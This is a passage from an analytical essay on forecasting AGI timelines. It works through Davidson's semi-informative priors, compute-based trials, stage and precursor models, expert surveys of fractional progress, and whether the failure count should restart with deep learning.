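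This matters because Davidson would ideally have counted all the compute that goes into AI research, and used the largest single run only because it was easier to measure and forecast. The substitution doesn't change the number of trials if final runs take a steady share of the total, since a trial is a percentage increase in compute and both quantities then grow at the same rate. If companies now use a larger share of their compute for experiments than they did in 2020, the largest run understates how many trials have taken place. Data from three companies over about a year aren't enough to tell whether that share has grown.

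Multiplying the central forecasts for spending and price implies that the largest training run in 2036 will use about 22,000 times the compute of GPT-3. Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of, used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute in 2025. Growth should be compared in factors of ten, because each contains the same number of 1% increases. In Davidson's central case, compute grows by 4.3 factors of ten over sixteen years, and it had grown by 3.2 after five.

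### Trials used up, and trials still to come

Faster growth in compute lowers the estimate because more trials have already failed. It may also push the estimate up, because more trials could take place by 2036 than Davidson expected, but only if growth continues past the level where he thought it would stop.

The evolution-based version of the compute calculation shows this best, and it carries half of the starting weight on compute. It starts counting at 10²¹ operations, a rough estimate of the computation a human brain performs in two weeks, assuming nobody could develop and debug an AGI with less. It gives a 50% chance of AGI by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems during evolution. Measured in factors of ten, β is therefore 20.

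GPT-3 was 2.5 factors of ten past the starting point, and a $1 billion training run in 2036 would be another 4.3 beyond that. The estimate was therefore 4.3/(20 + 2.5 + 4.3), or 16%. Grok 4 is 5.7 factors of ten past the starting point, which leaves 1.1 before the same endpoint and lowers the estimate to 1.1/(20 + 5.7 + 1.1), or 4%. If the endpoint is a $100 billion run instead, 3.1 remain and the estimate is 11%. That endpoint would have given 22% in 2020.

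For the estimate to get back to 16%, the compute used in the largest training run would have to grow another 100,000-fold by 2036, or about threefold a year for ten years. It has recently grown faster, at about fivefold a year, but that can't continue for the whole decade. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year until 2036, a single run would cost around $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year.

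A slowdown could come well before then. The leading companies have been growing partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips once that share is large enough. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would still grow by four more factors of ten over ten years.

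The direction of the update also depends on the shape of the prior. Davidson considered an alternative that spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten in compute between 10²¹ and 10⁴¹, and keeps the other 20% for AGI needing more than that. Under this alternative, each factor of ten that passes without AGI raises the chance of success in the next one, because fewer possibilities remain. That chance rose from 4.4% after GPT-3 to 5.2% after Grok 4. Davidson thought this a better model for someone confident that AGI would need no more compute than evolution used. That confidence has to come from an argument about how AGI could be built, so it is hard to defend as an outside view.

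### Reweighting the versions

The last step is to combine the versions again, after adjusting their weights for the six years without AGI. Davidson shows that fixed weights lead to contradictions. Suppose Alex thinks a button is equally likely to be a dud that never makes a sound or to make a sound on half of all presses. If Alex never changes these weights, he gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound, even after several silent ones. That implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses, which contradicts his belief that the button has a 50% chance of being a dud.

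Reweighting can change the estimate a lot. In one test, Davidson started with equal weights on calendar years and on an optimistic compute version in which doubling compute helps as much as doubling total research. By 2020 the compute version had lost over half its weight, and the chance of AGI by 2036 was 8.3%, compared with 13% under fixed weights. When he used the evolution-based version instead, its weight rose to 55%, because its count of failures had started so recently that there was little evidence against it.

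It has had more of a chance since. The evolution-based version went through 2.5 factors of ten without AGI before 2021 and has gone through at least 3.2 more since then. Given how fast compute grew, it put the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2026 at about 12%, compared with 3% for researcher-years and under 2% for calendar years. Still, even this version thought non-arrival much the likelier outcome, so the weights have moved only a little:

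| Version | Starting weight | End of 2020 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 33% | 34% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 26% | 26% |
| Compute (three versions) | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 13% | 14% |

Rebuilding the central combination from its published inputs gives 7.4% for AGI by 2036, seen from the end of 2020. (Davidson's own figure is 7.5% in one place and 8.0% in another.) Seen from the end of 2026, with researcher growth still at 11%, the result depends on what happens to compute:

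| Largest training run | Growth after Grok 4, up to 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at Davidson's central forecast ($1 billion) | 13-fold | 3.1% |
| Reaches his aggressive forecast ($100 billion) | 1,300-fold | 4.6% |
| Grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales | 9,500-fold | 5.2% |
| Grows fivefold a year throughout | 10 million-fold | 7.1% |

If compute had instead grown at a steady pace towards the $1 billion run, the answer today would be 4.5%. The surprise in compute has therefore had little net effect on the estimate, provided that growth continues to something like a $100 billion run. If growth stops much sooner, the surprise has lowered the estimate. Even in the impossible last row, the estimate doesn't return to 7.4%. Reweighting since 2020 accounts for little of this, since freezing the weights at their 2020 values would only raise the 4.6% to 4.8%.

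These figures are probably a little too high, because Grok 4 is only the largest training run that outsiders know about. If a company has since trained a model with ten times as much compute, about what the fivefold trend predicts, then another tenfold increase has failed to produce AGI and the 4.6% falls to 3.8%.

It is strange to treat all this compute purely as a string of failures, because companies don't multiply their spending on training runs a hundredfold for no reason. Davidson thought a $100 billion run was plausible only if earlier, cheaper ones had shown promise and made money, so even a forecaster who knows only the spending figures could guess that earlier runs had gone well. He noted a similar drawback of his researcher-year trials. The field's rapid growth was itself a sign of impressive progress, and none of his definitions of a trial took that into account.

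## How can a prior take account of progress, not only of AGI's absence?

To take account of progress, a prior has to include a variable that progress can change. In Davidson's basic model, AGI arrives in a single step, so 1957 and 2025 count equally as failed trials, however much progress was made in each year.

The hypotheses in this one-step model are the possible values of p, the chance that a trial produces AGI. Because p only describes whether AGI arrives, setting it to 1/50 or 1/1000 gives no probability that by 2026 an AI will finish day-long programming jobs but lose money running a café. Evidence about anything short of AGI has no likelihood ratio in this model, so the forecaster has to ignore it.

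Ignoring progress does little harm for some inventions. Thomas Edison looked for a lamp filament by testing one material after another, and he learned little from a failed fibre about how close he was to a good one. But nobody in ancient Greece could have made an electric lamp, however many times they tried, because they had no generators or good vacuum pumps. Progress on generators and pumps was evidence about when lamps would arrive, and a count of failed lamps would have left it out.

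### Several parts, each with its own difficulty

The simplest way for a prior to take account of progress is to split AGI into parts. In Davidson's conjunctive model, the parts are independent, each has its own semi-informative prior, and AGI arrives when the last one is complete. The parts could be abilities, such as driving, teaching and consulting, or breakthroughs, such as good memory and long-range planning. If each part has a chance F(N) of being completed within N years, the chance of completing all k parts is F(N)^k.

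Splitting AGI into parts this way lowers its estimated probability unless each part is assumed to be easier than the whole. Davidson therefore kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at about 25% and adjusted each part's first-trial probability to fit. That probability is 1/300 with a single part, 1/100 with two parts, and about 1/17 with ten.

The hazard then starts near zero, climbs, and overtakes the one-step model's after 25 to 50 years, which fits the intuition that AGI was more likely to arrive in 1970 than in 1957. Davidson also simulated a sequential model, in which the steps must be completed in order, at most one per trial. This makes AGI even less likely in the early decades. With ten steps, the hazard takes about 50 years to overtake the one-step model's.

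Neither version uses evidence of progress, since both account only for the fact that at least one part is missing. In an appendix, Davidson supposes that the forecaster also knows how many parts remain. He gives each part a first-trial probability of 1/2, as in Laplace's rule, and assumes 64 years of failure. The last column below applies the same formula to 70 failures and the ten years remaining.

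| Parts still unsolved | AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2120, seen from 2020 | AGI by 2036, seen from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 61% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 37% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 22% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 14% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% | 0.003% |

Each column lists the powers of its first entry. Even with a very generous first-trial probability, three missing parts are enough to bring the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1%.

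The table's estimates don't depend on how many parts there were to begin with. If AGI had 1,000 parts and 997 were complete, the estimate in 2020 would still be 0.8%. The model assumes that the parts' difficulties are independent, so the 997 successes are no evidence about the other three. The only relevant evidence is that each of the three remains unsolved after 64 years of effort, which suggests that each is hard. Most people would expect a field that had solved 997 problems to solve the last three quickly.

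In this model, progress therefore affects the estimate only by reducing the number of missing parts. A forecaster who counted three missing parts in 2020 and one at the end of 2026 would raise their estimate from 0.8% to 12%, whether the other two had taken little effort or a lot.

Davidson calls the independence assumption fairly unrealistic, though he points out that a conjunctive model needs only two roughly independent parts to improve on a one-step model. The assumption is hard to believe for AI since 2020. As language models got bigger, they improved together at translation, programming and answering exam questions, because the same method produced all three improvements.

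### Parts that share a rate

Now make the opposite assumption, that a single unknown rate governs every part. Suppose AGI needs ten stages, which arrive at random at an average of λ a year. A convenient prior for λ is the Gamma distribution with parameters 1 and 10. It amounts to starting in 1956 as if one stage had already arrived in ten years, much as virtual successes and failures stood in for evidence about p. After k stages in t years, the distribution becomes

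λ ~ Gamma(1 + k, 10 + t),

which has a mean of (1 + k)/(10 + t). Writing a for 1 + k and b for 10 + t, the chance of exactly j more stages in the next s years is

C(a + j − 1, j) × (b/(b + s))^a × (s/(b + s))^j,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from n.

Suppose four stages were complete by the end of 2020. Then a is 5 and b is 74, so the expected rate is about one stage every 15 years. AGI by 2036 would require completing six more stages in 16 years, and the formula gives that a probability of about 0.3%.

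Now suppose that three more stages are complete by the end of 2026, for a total of seven. Then a is 8 and b is 80, so the expected rate is one stage a decade. AGI by 2036 requires at least three more stages in ten years. The chances of completing none, one or two are 39.0%, 34.6% and 17.3%, which leaves about a 9% chance of AGI by 2036.

So the estimate has risen about 26-fold, even though less time remains. The shorter window alone would cut it from 0.3% to 0.04%. Counting three stages as completed raises it to 4%. The remaining rise, to 9%, comes from learning that stages arrive faster than the forecaster thought. Davidson's approach excludes this last effect because it treats the parts as independent.

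A second forecaster has the same prior but learns only that AGI has not arrived. Their estimate for 2036 falls from 9.6% at the end of 2020 to 6.1% at the end of 2026. They started much higher than the first forecaster because they could not rule out that nine stages were already complete in 2020. Learning that the true number was four would have lowered their estimate. Evidence of progress raises an estimate only if it shows more progress than the forecaster had assumed, and someone who knows nothing about the state of AI has implicitly assumed quite a lot.

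The trouble is that the ten, the four and the seven are all invented. Nobody has an agreed list of the stages on the way to AGI, and small changes to the count matter enormously:

| Stages complete at end of 2026 | AGI by 2036 if it needs 10 | If it needs 11 | If it needs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 9% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 31% | 11% | 3.6% |

Two people could easily differ by one in how many stages they count as complete. If an AI finishes day-long programming jobs, one person might say the "programming" stage is done, while the other might think that stage includes working out what the customer wants.

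Averaging over the possible totals is better than picking one, but the result still depends on which totals are included. Equal weights on 10, 11 and 12 give 4%. Adding 9, again with equal weights, gives almost 10%, because a total of 9 would leave only two stages to go.

The total may also grow as the work proceeds. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that some problems, such as self-driving cars and AGI, reveal their full extent only after people have solved part of them, so new work appears almost as fast as the field completes the old. In the example, a forecaster sees half the unfinished work on the original list, three stages, completed between 2020 and 2026, but discovers two new stages. Their estimate ends up at 0.7%, only 0.4 percentage points above the 0.3% they started with.

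The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. At the end of 2020, it implied only about a 1% chance of three or more stages within six years. The rate may have risen, or the count of stages may be too generous. If stages now arrive every two years on average, the chance of three more by 2036 is 88%, not 9%. Abilities also don't all advance together, as the uneven gains of 2025 showed. Their progress is probably somewhere between sharing one rate and being completely independent.

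The Median Group published a similar model that counts insights. It starts with a probability distribution over the share of the necessary discoveries already made, then extends the pace of discovery since 1945 in a straight line. It counts only discoveries at least as significant as LSTMs, a neural-network design from 1997. The model gave a 4% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 15% by 2100. Epoch AI reviewed it alongside Davidson's model, and Epoch AI's staff gave the Median Group's model 3% of their total weight, compared with 28% for Davidson's. The Median Group's model would also capture little of the progress since 2020, because much of that progress came from training familiar designs with more compute.

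### Forecasting a precursor

A forecaster can also predict something that should come before AGI, rather than AGI itself. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) tried to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much work remained. *New Paper* (2013), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their description of this as predicting when AI would "start taxiing to the runway", not when it would take off.

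They chose a Pareto distribution for the wait. If the wait has already lasted x years, the chance that it ends before reaching cx years is

1 − c^(−α),

whatever x is. With α equal to 1, a wait of 20 years has an even chance of ending within the next 20, and a wait of 70 years has an even chance of ending within the next 70. Compared with a normal distribution that has the same median, this puts more of the probability in the near future, and Fallenstein and Mennen concluded that people should put more emphasis on short-term strategies.

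Davidson shows that Laplace's rule becomes this distribution as the trials get shorter. He makes the same objection to both, that the chance of success in the next year after one failed year shouldn't equal the chance of success in the next thirty years after thirty failed years.

A precursor is useful because its absence is evidence that the event it precedes isn't near. Davidson's example is a large settlement on Mars. We can rule one out for the next few years without a prior, because we would see the preparations long in advance. It would make more sense to use the prior to predict when those preparations will start.

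Getting from the precursor to AGI takes a second forecast, of the lag between them. The chance of AGI by year T is the sum, over each year s up to T, of

P(precursor arrives in year s) × P(lag is at most T − s).

Suppose some precursor always comes at least five years before AGI and has not appeared by the end of 2026. Then AGI by 2036 requires the precursor by 2031. The precursor should be easier to achieve than AGI, so we can give it a first-trial probability of 1/100. With calendar-year trials since 1956, its chance of arriving by 2031 is 5/174, or 2.9%, so the probability of AGI by 2036 is at most 2.9%. If the precursor appeared next month, that limit would no longer apply, and the estimate would depend entirely on the lag between the precursor and AGI.

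AI has probably not begun to "taxi" by Fallenstein and Mennen's test, because forecasters still disagree widely about how much work remains, even though they have far more data than in 2013.

More recent forecasts use measurable precursors. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that can take over the coding in AI development. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI already speeds up work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity to extrapolate is uplift minus 1. As an illustration, if uplift is 2 today and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 17, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings. In the full version, the doubling time shrinks as AI automates more coding tasks, and the model calculates the uplift that corresponds to an automated coder instead of taking it as an input. This is an inside-view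 forecast, and even a perfect one would leave open how long it takes to get from automating coding to automating virtually all cognitive work.

There may also be no precursor to find. A commenter under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* imagines rolling a die until it lands on 1. Just before the successful roll, the player still correctly expects to need about 20 more. This is the one-step model with a known p. If AGI depends on a single lucky idea, there is no progress to observe, so the one-step model is not flawed for leaving progress out.

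### Estimating the fraction covered

The most direct method is to ask how far the field has come. If it covered a fraction f of the distance in t years and keeps up the same pace, the time remaining is

t(1 − f)/f.

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson applied this to the area he knew best, the use of probability in AI. Hanson, an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, guessed that the area had come 5–10% of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. At that rate, the rest would take 180 to 380 years. He concluded that human-level abilities were probably at least a century away.

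Over the next five years Hanson put the same question to about fifteen experts. He asked about progress in each field as it was defined twenty years before, because people looking back can define a field around whatever went well. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings thought that programs for constraint satisfaction had passed human level twenty years earlier.

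AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated these answers and those from a larger survey of machine-learning researchers in 2016. "HLAI" is human-level AI, which here means that the median subfield has reached human level at its own tasks. That is easier than AGI. The results depend heavily on who answered:

| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
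|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

One explanation is that progress had sped up, so veterans were averaging over slow decades that newcomers had never seen. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents reported acceleration in their subfield. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have witnessed. The answers were somewhat inconsistent, too. Responses from people who named machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to reach human level, while responses from those who named a narrow subfield implied 44, although the whole field can hardly reach human level before most of its parts.

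AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, an earlier tally, found that only one of Hanson's experts had noticed acceleration. By 2017, four of the nine who answered had. Their estimates of progress now look far too slow, at least for language. In 2013 Claire Cardie thought that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human-level performance in twenty years, one of the most optimistic answers Hanson received. At a constant pace, the field would reach that level in 2093.

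Davidson accepts that a good enough measure of this kind would make his prior redundant. If people can tell what fraction of the way they have come, and that fraction rises steadily, they should extrapolate it instead of using first-trial probabilities. He gives the number of transistors on a chip as an example. His framework would still apply in such a case, but using it would be as pointless as forming a prior over the release date of an iPhone that Apple has already announced.

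AI now meets half of that condition, because the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising fairly steadily. At the current 14 points a year, it would reach 200 in a little over two years and 300 in more than nine, but nobody knows what score AGI would have. A score might not capture AGI at all, since the benchmarks in the index leave out most of what goes wrong in the café. Davidson's prior is therefore still somewhat useful, because we can measure the rate of progress but not what fraction of the way to AGI we have come.

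### What each method needs

| Method | What the forecaster has to supply | How progress changes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One step | First-trial probability; number of failures | It doesn't |
| Independent parts | The same for each part; how many parts remain | Fewer parts remain |
| Shared rate | Total number of stages; how many are complete; a prior on the rate | Fewer stages remain, and the expected rate changes |
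| Precursor | A choice of precursor; a forecast of it; the lag to AGI | The precursor arrives, or moves closer on a measured trend |
| Fraction covered | Starting point, present position and end point; future pace | The fraction rises, and the implied pace changes |

Every method that learns from progress needs someone to look at AI systems and judge how much progress they represent, which the isolated forecaster of 1956 could not do. This judgement can be simple, but it largely determines the estimate. In the shared-rate example, whether the list has ten items or twelve matters much more than the Gamma prior and the formula.

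For someone who wants to stay close to the outside view, the shared-rate model is probably the best of these. It updates on both the amount and the speed of progress, and it requires the forecaster to write down a list of stages that others can dispute. The list is more useful if it was written before the progress it measures. A forecaster who writes it in 2026 already knows which stages AI has reached, and can get almost any answer in the table by splitting one stage or merging two.

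The pace of progress has to be judged separately from the list of stages. The 2016 survey gives 142 years or 24, depending largely on how far back the respondents' experience went. The stage model gives 9% or 88%, depending on whether the rate comes from seventy years of AI research or from the last six.

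## Should the count of years restart with deep learning?

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has produced almost all the progress since 2020. Restarting the count with deep learning makes a big difference only if the forecaster also thinks it was promising from the outset. Counting failures from 2012 instead of 1956 raises the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 2.6% to 3.1% if the first-trial probability is 1/300, and from 10% to 23% if it is 1/20.

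### Why earlier failures might not count

Davidson defines the regime start-time as a date before which the failure to build AGI is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. The case for a date around 2012 is that AI researchers before then mostly wrote rules by hand or trained networks that were tiny by today's standards. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and much of the field turned to deep learning. If AGI eventually comes from enormous trained networks, a year spent writing rules in 1975 should barely count as a failed attempt to build it.

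Data on training compute help quantify this argument. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) compiles training compute figures for 123 milestone systems. Its trend line rises from about 3 × 10⁴ operations in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010. The evolution-based version of Davidson's calculation puts the minimum for AGI at 10²¹ operations, five million times the 2010 figure. If that minimum is right, nobody had a real chance of building AGI before 2010.

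But some of the old evidence still applies. The goal is the same, and if human mental work is hard to automate because it is so varied, every method faces that problem. Neural networks also predate deep learning, and the earlier ones had failures of their own. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on simple neural networks in a 1969 book. According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser (2016) cites, funding for neural-network research then almost disappeared.

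A compromise is to count each early year as a fraction of a trial. Davidson did this when he tested a start date of 5000 BC. He weighted each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, so the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.3% if each year from 1956 to 2012 counts as a quarter of a trial, 5.6% if each counts in full, and 8.1% if the count restarts in 2012.

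### Davidson's late starts

The late date that Davidson tested was 2000. By his estimate, that was roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine with the computing power of a human brain, which he took to be 10¹⁵ operations a second. Combined with a high first-trial probability and bold forecasts of inputs, it gave these chances of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020:

| What counts as a trial | Usual start | Late start |
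|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest system | 22% | 28% |

Starting the count late matters most for researcher-years because their rapid growth had produced many failed trials, which a late start excludes. If total researcher-years grow at 16% a year, the 64 years to 2020 contain about 950 trials, and the 20 years from 2000 contain only about 300.

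In the compute row, the late start is instead the point when training runs passed 10²¹ operations, around 2015 on the trend in Sevilla and colleagues' data. The 22% already includes that late start at half weight, so the two figures are close.

The start date hardly matters when the first-trial probability is low. When trials are calendar years, moving the start to 2000 raised the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8% with a first-trial probability of 1/300, and left it at 1.5% with 1/1000. Davidson gave late starts a weight of only 15% in his central estimate of 8%, all of it through one compute-based version, and a weight of 80% in his high estimate of 18%.

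### Counting from 2012

The next table repeats the calendar-year calculation for the ten years from the end of 2026, with one virtual success. The second column lists the year by which a forecaster who started counting in 2012 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving, which shows how optimistic each first-trial probability would have been then.

| First-trial probability | Even chance of AGI by | AGI by 2036, start in 1956 | AGI by 2036, start in 2012 |
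|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2311 | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| 1/100 | 2111 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 1/20 | 2031 | 10% | 23% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 2013 | 12% | 40% |

A restart removes 56 failures from the denominator. At 1/300, the denominator only falls from 379 to 323, because most of it is virtual failures, which represent the forecaster's initial scepticism. At 1/2, the forecaster starts with almost no scepticism, so the denominator falls from 81 to 25.

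The long count also limits how high the estimate can be. After 70 failures, the chance of AGI in the next ten years cannot exceed 12.5%, however high the first-trial probability. After 14 failures, the limit is 42%. Restarting the count therefore makes a high estimate possible, but it is not evidence for one.

The restart matters more when trials are defined by researcher-years. If researcher-years grow at 11% a year, the estimate rises from 5.0% to 6.9% at 1/300, and from 8.3% to 16% at 1/100.

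A change of start date can also be expressed as a change in first-trial probability. Davidson points out that someone who started at 1/10 and saw ten failures is in the same position as someone who started at 1/20 and saw none. Likewise, starting at 1/100 in 2012 is equivalent to starting at 1/44 in 1956. Anyone who accepts 1/100 in 2012 but finds 1/44 in 1956 too optimistic needs to explain what made 2012 special.

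A first-trial probability of 1/20 in 2012 has to come from a judgement that neural networks would keep improving until they could do most mental work, not from the change of date. Davidson's reasons for staying at or below 1/100 came from other technologies and scientific fields, and AlexNet's victory didn't change how often those succeed. The judgement about neural networks may well be right, but it is a claim about evidence that the forecaster in isolation never sees.

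Davidson already knew about the switch to deep learning when he published in 2021, so someone who restarts the count today is mostly revising the prior, not updating on new evidence. The new evidence since 2020 is that deep learning looks more promising.

### Two possible breaks

There is good evidence that training compute began growing faster around 2010. Sevilla and colleagues found that the compute used to train milestone systems doubled about every 21 months before then (interval 17 to 29) and about every six months afterwards (interval four to nine). The earlier trend is estimated from only 19 systems over nearly six decades, but the two intervals are far apart.

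The isolated forecaster could detect this break, since the annual messages include compute figures. But it isn't a reason to discard the earlier failures. Faster compute growth means more trials each year, and the compute version of the calculation already counts them. To discard the old trials, a forecaster would also have to claim that AGI was out of reach at the old levels of compute.

The other candidate for restarting the count is 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A strict outside view can't use this break, because it is a change in what AI systems can do. The two dates are also six months apart, and Ho and colleagues note that the change may have been gradual.

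According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post on how Cotra's compute forecast has fared, these are the only two kinks in AI's history so far. The post describes the second as interesting but much smaller than the paradigm shift that Eliezer Yudkowsky expected would make such forecasts obsolete. That seems right, because reasoning models are still large neural networks that first learn to predict text. The failures of 2012 to 2024 therefore remain relevant to them. Restarting the count in 2024 would give 3.2% at 1/300 and 32% at 1/20.

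### Giving each break a probability

A forecaster who is unsure about a break doesn't have to choose between dates. A change-point model gives a prior probability to each possible break, and to there having been none, then updates them all:

P(break at k | data) ∝ P(break at k) × P(data before k) × P(data after k).

The model calculates the last two terms using a separate unknown rate for each period. If there was no break, a single unknown rate covers both periods. The forecast is an average over all the possibilities, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

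Epoch AI used a simpler, related method for one of the curves it fitted to capability trends. It fitted a line that could bend once, using a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters to choose whether and where the bend occurred. This gives a single answer, whereas a change-point model includes uncertainty about the date of the change in the forecast.

Now apply the model to the only data that the basic calendar-year calculation uses, which is 70 years without AGI. With one virtual success and β virtual failures, the probability of n failures in a row is β/(β + n). The two hypotheses therefore give the data these probabilities:

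- no break: β/(β + 70);
- a break in 2012: β/(β + 56) × β/(β + 14).

With a first-trial probability of 1/20, β is 19, and the results are 21% and 15%. So non-arrival is evidence *against* a fresh start. A new era would have brought a new chance of quick success, and the quick success didn't happen. If the forecaster began with even odds on a break in 2012, the table shows where they end up:

| First-trial probability in each era | Probability of a 2012 break, after updating | AGI by 2036 |
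|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 50% | 2.9% |
| 1/100 | 49% | 6.8% |
| 1/20 | 41% | 15% |
| 1/2 | 8% | 14% |

The estimate from Laplace's rule changes most. It was 40% when the restart was treated as certain, but with even odds on the restart, the seventy years without AGI lower it to 14%.

The forecaster could also suppose that deep learning was more promising than what came before, for example 1/20 after 2012 compared with 1/300 earlier. If they give this a 10% prior probability, and the other 90% to a count that never restarts, at 1/300, the absence of AGI so far reduces the 10% to 6%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.9%. If they start at 50% instead, the chance is 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the probability that deep learning was that promising. The absence of AGI can only lower that probability, so raising it requires other evidence, such as the progress of AI systems.

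### Choosing the date afterwards

Nobody would propose restarting the count in 2012 if deep learning had failed. A forecaster who picks the start of an era after seeing it succeed is using that success to discard the earlier years of failure, and may then count the same success again as a reason to raise the estimate.

This objection matters fairly little for the choice of start date, because moving the date changes the results only slightly. Sevilla and colleagues get nearly the same doubling time whether the deep learning era begins in 2010 or 2012. At a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 2000 to 2015 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 7.4% to 8.3%. A change-point model can also adjust for the forecaster's freedom to search for a break year. If the 50% prior on a break is spread evenly over every year instead of concentrated on 2012, the estimate at a first-trial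 probability of 1/20 falls from 15% to 13%.

Hindsight distorts the first-trial probability more. Someone who now says that deep learning deserved 1/20 in 2012 can't easily ignore what has happened since. It helps to check what people said at the time, or to use a criterion that doesn't depend on success. One such criterion is the affordability of brain-scale compute, which Davidson uses, although he too chose it after deep learning had taken off.

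Breaks in the trend are also easy to find. Sevilla and colleagues report another in late 2015, when companies began training some models with far more compute than the trend predicted. They chose by intuition which systems belonged to the new group, then found a statistical threshold to justify the choice, and they acknowledge that other interpretations are possible.

### Earlier new eras

AI has seemed to enter a new era before. Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history for Open Philanthropy, places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, when most of the excitement was about programs that manipulated symbols. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted a computer world chess champion within ten years. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in about 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to around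 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years and another 32% within 50.

The next wave came in the early 1980s with expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists. One configured computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Nearly every major American company had an AI group.

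These precedents count against restarting with a high first-trial probability. A rule that restarted at 1/20 in 1956, 1980 and 2012 would have given a 9% chance of no AGI in any of the three eras, which is what happened. The same rule at 1/100 would have given 53%, so the record favours the more cautious rule by almost six to one. Even if the individual years before 2012 don't count as failed trials, the earlier eras ended without AGI, and that should lower the first-trial probability for a new era.

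One reply is that the eras differed. Muehlhauser concludes that the 1980s boom was mostly about useful narrow systems, and that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. Without 1980, the record favours the cautious rule by a little under four to one. Retellings also exaggerate some of the early hype. Minsky denied saying the most extreme line attributed to him, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away.

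A better reply is that deep learning has achieved far more than earlier methods had after a similar time. I find this persuasive, but it again relies on what AI has achieved rather than on how many years have passed. It also isn't obvious that a careful observer in the 1960s would have recognized that the optimism was misplaced. Muehlhauser guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms would have persuaded him at the time, but says he can't be confident of that.

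### A break still to come

Perhaps deep learning as it exists today can't reach AGI, and the approach that can hasn't been found yet. In that case, the 14 years since 2012 are no more relevant than the 56 before them, and AGI by 2036 requires researchers to find that approach and succeed with it soon afterwards.

As a rough illustration, AI eras that began in 1956, 1980 and 2012 suggest a new one about every 28 years, which gives about a 30% chance of another by 2036. Assume that AGI needs a new era and can come no earlier than the year after it begins. If the annual chance of AGI in that era also starts at 1/20, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 6%, compared with 23% if the present approach is enough.

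The answer to this objection is that a new approach might help without being necessary. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, partly because deep learning could lead to it quickly or someone could find something better in the meantime. The possibility of a new approach lowers the estimate only to the extent that AGI depends on finding one.

A forecaster who in 2012 gave deep learning a 50% chance of being enough for AGI, and who accepts the other assumptions here, should now lower that to about 37%, because if it were enough, AGI would probably have had a fair chance of arriving already. That gives a 12% chance of AGI by 2036, about half of what the simple restart gives at 1/20.

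## How does selection distort the evidence of progress?

Most evidence of AI progress reaches forecasters because somebody chose to run a test, publish a result or share a mistake, and those choices can make AI look better or worse than it is. Forecasters can correct for this by conditioning on how the evidence reached them as well as on its content. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio should compare the probability of *hearing the report* under each hypothesis, not the probability of the reported event, because the two differ whenever someone decides which events to report.

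### One success out of how many?

Suppose a forecaster thinks a lab's new model is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong model would solve 10% of open problems of a certain kind, and a weak one would solve 1%. The lab then announces that the model has solved one of these problems. If the lab tried only that problem, the announcement was ten times as likely with a strong model, and the forecaster should now be 91% confident that the model is strong.

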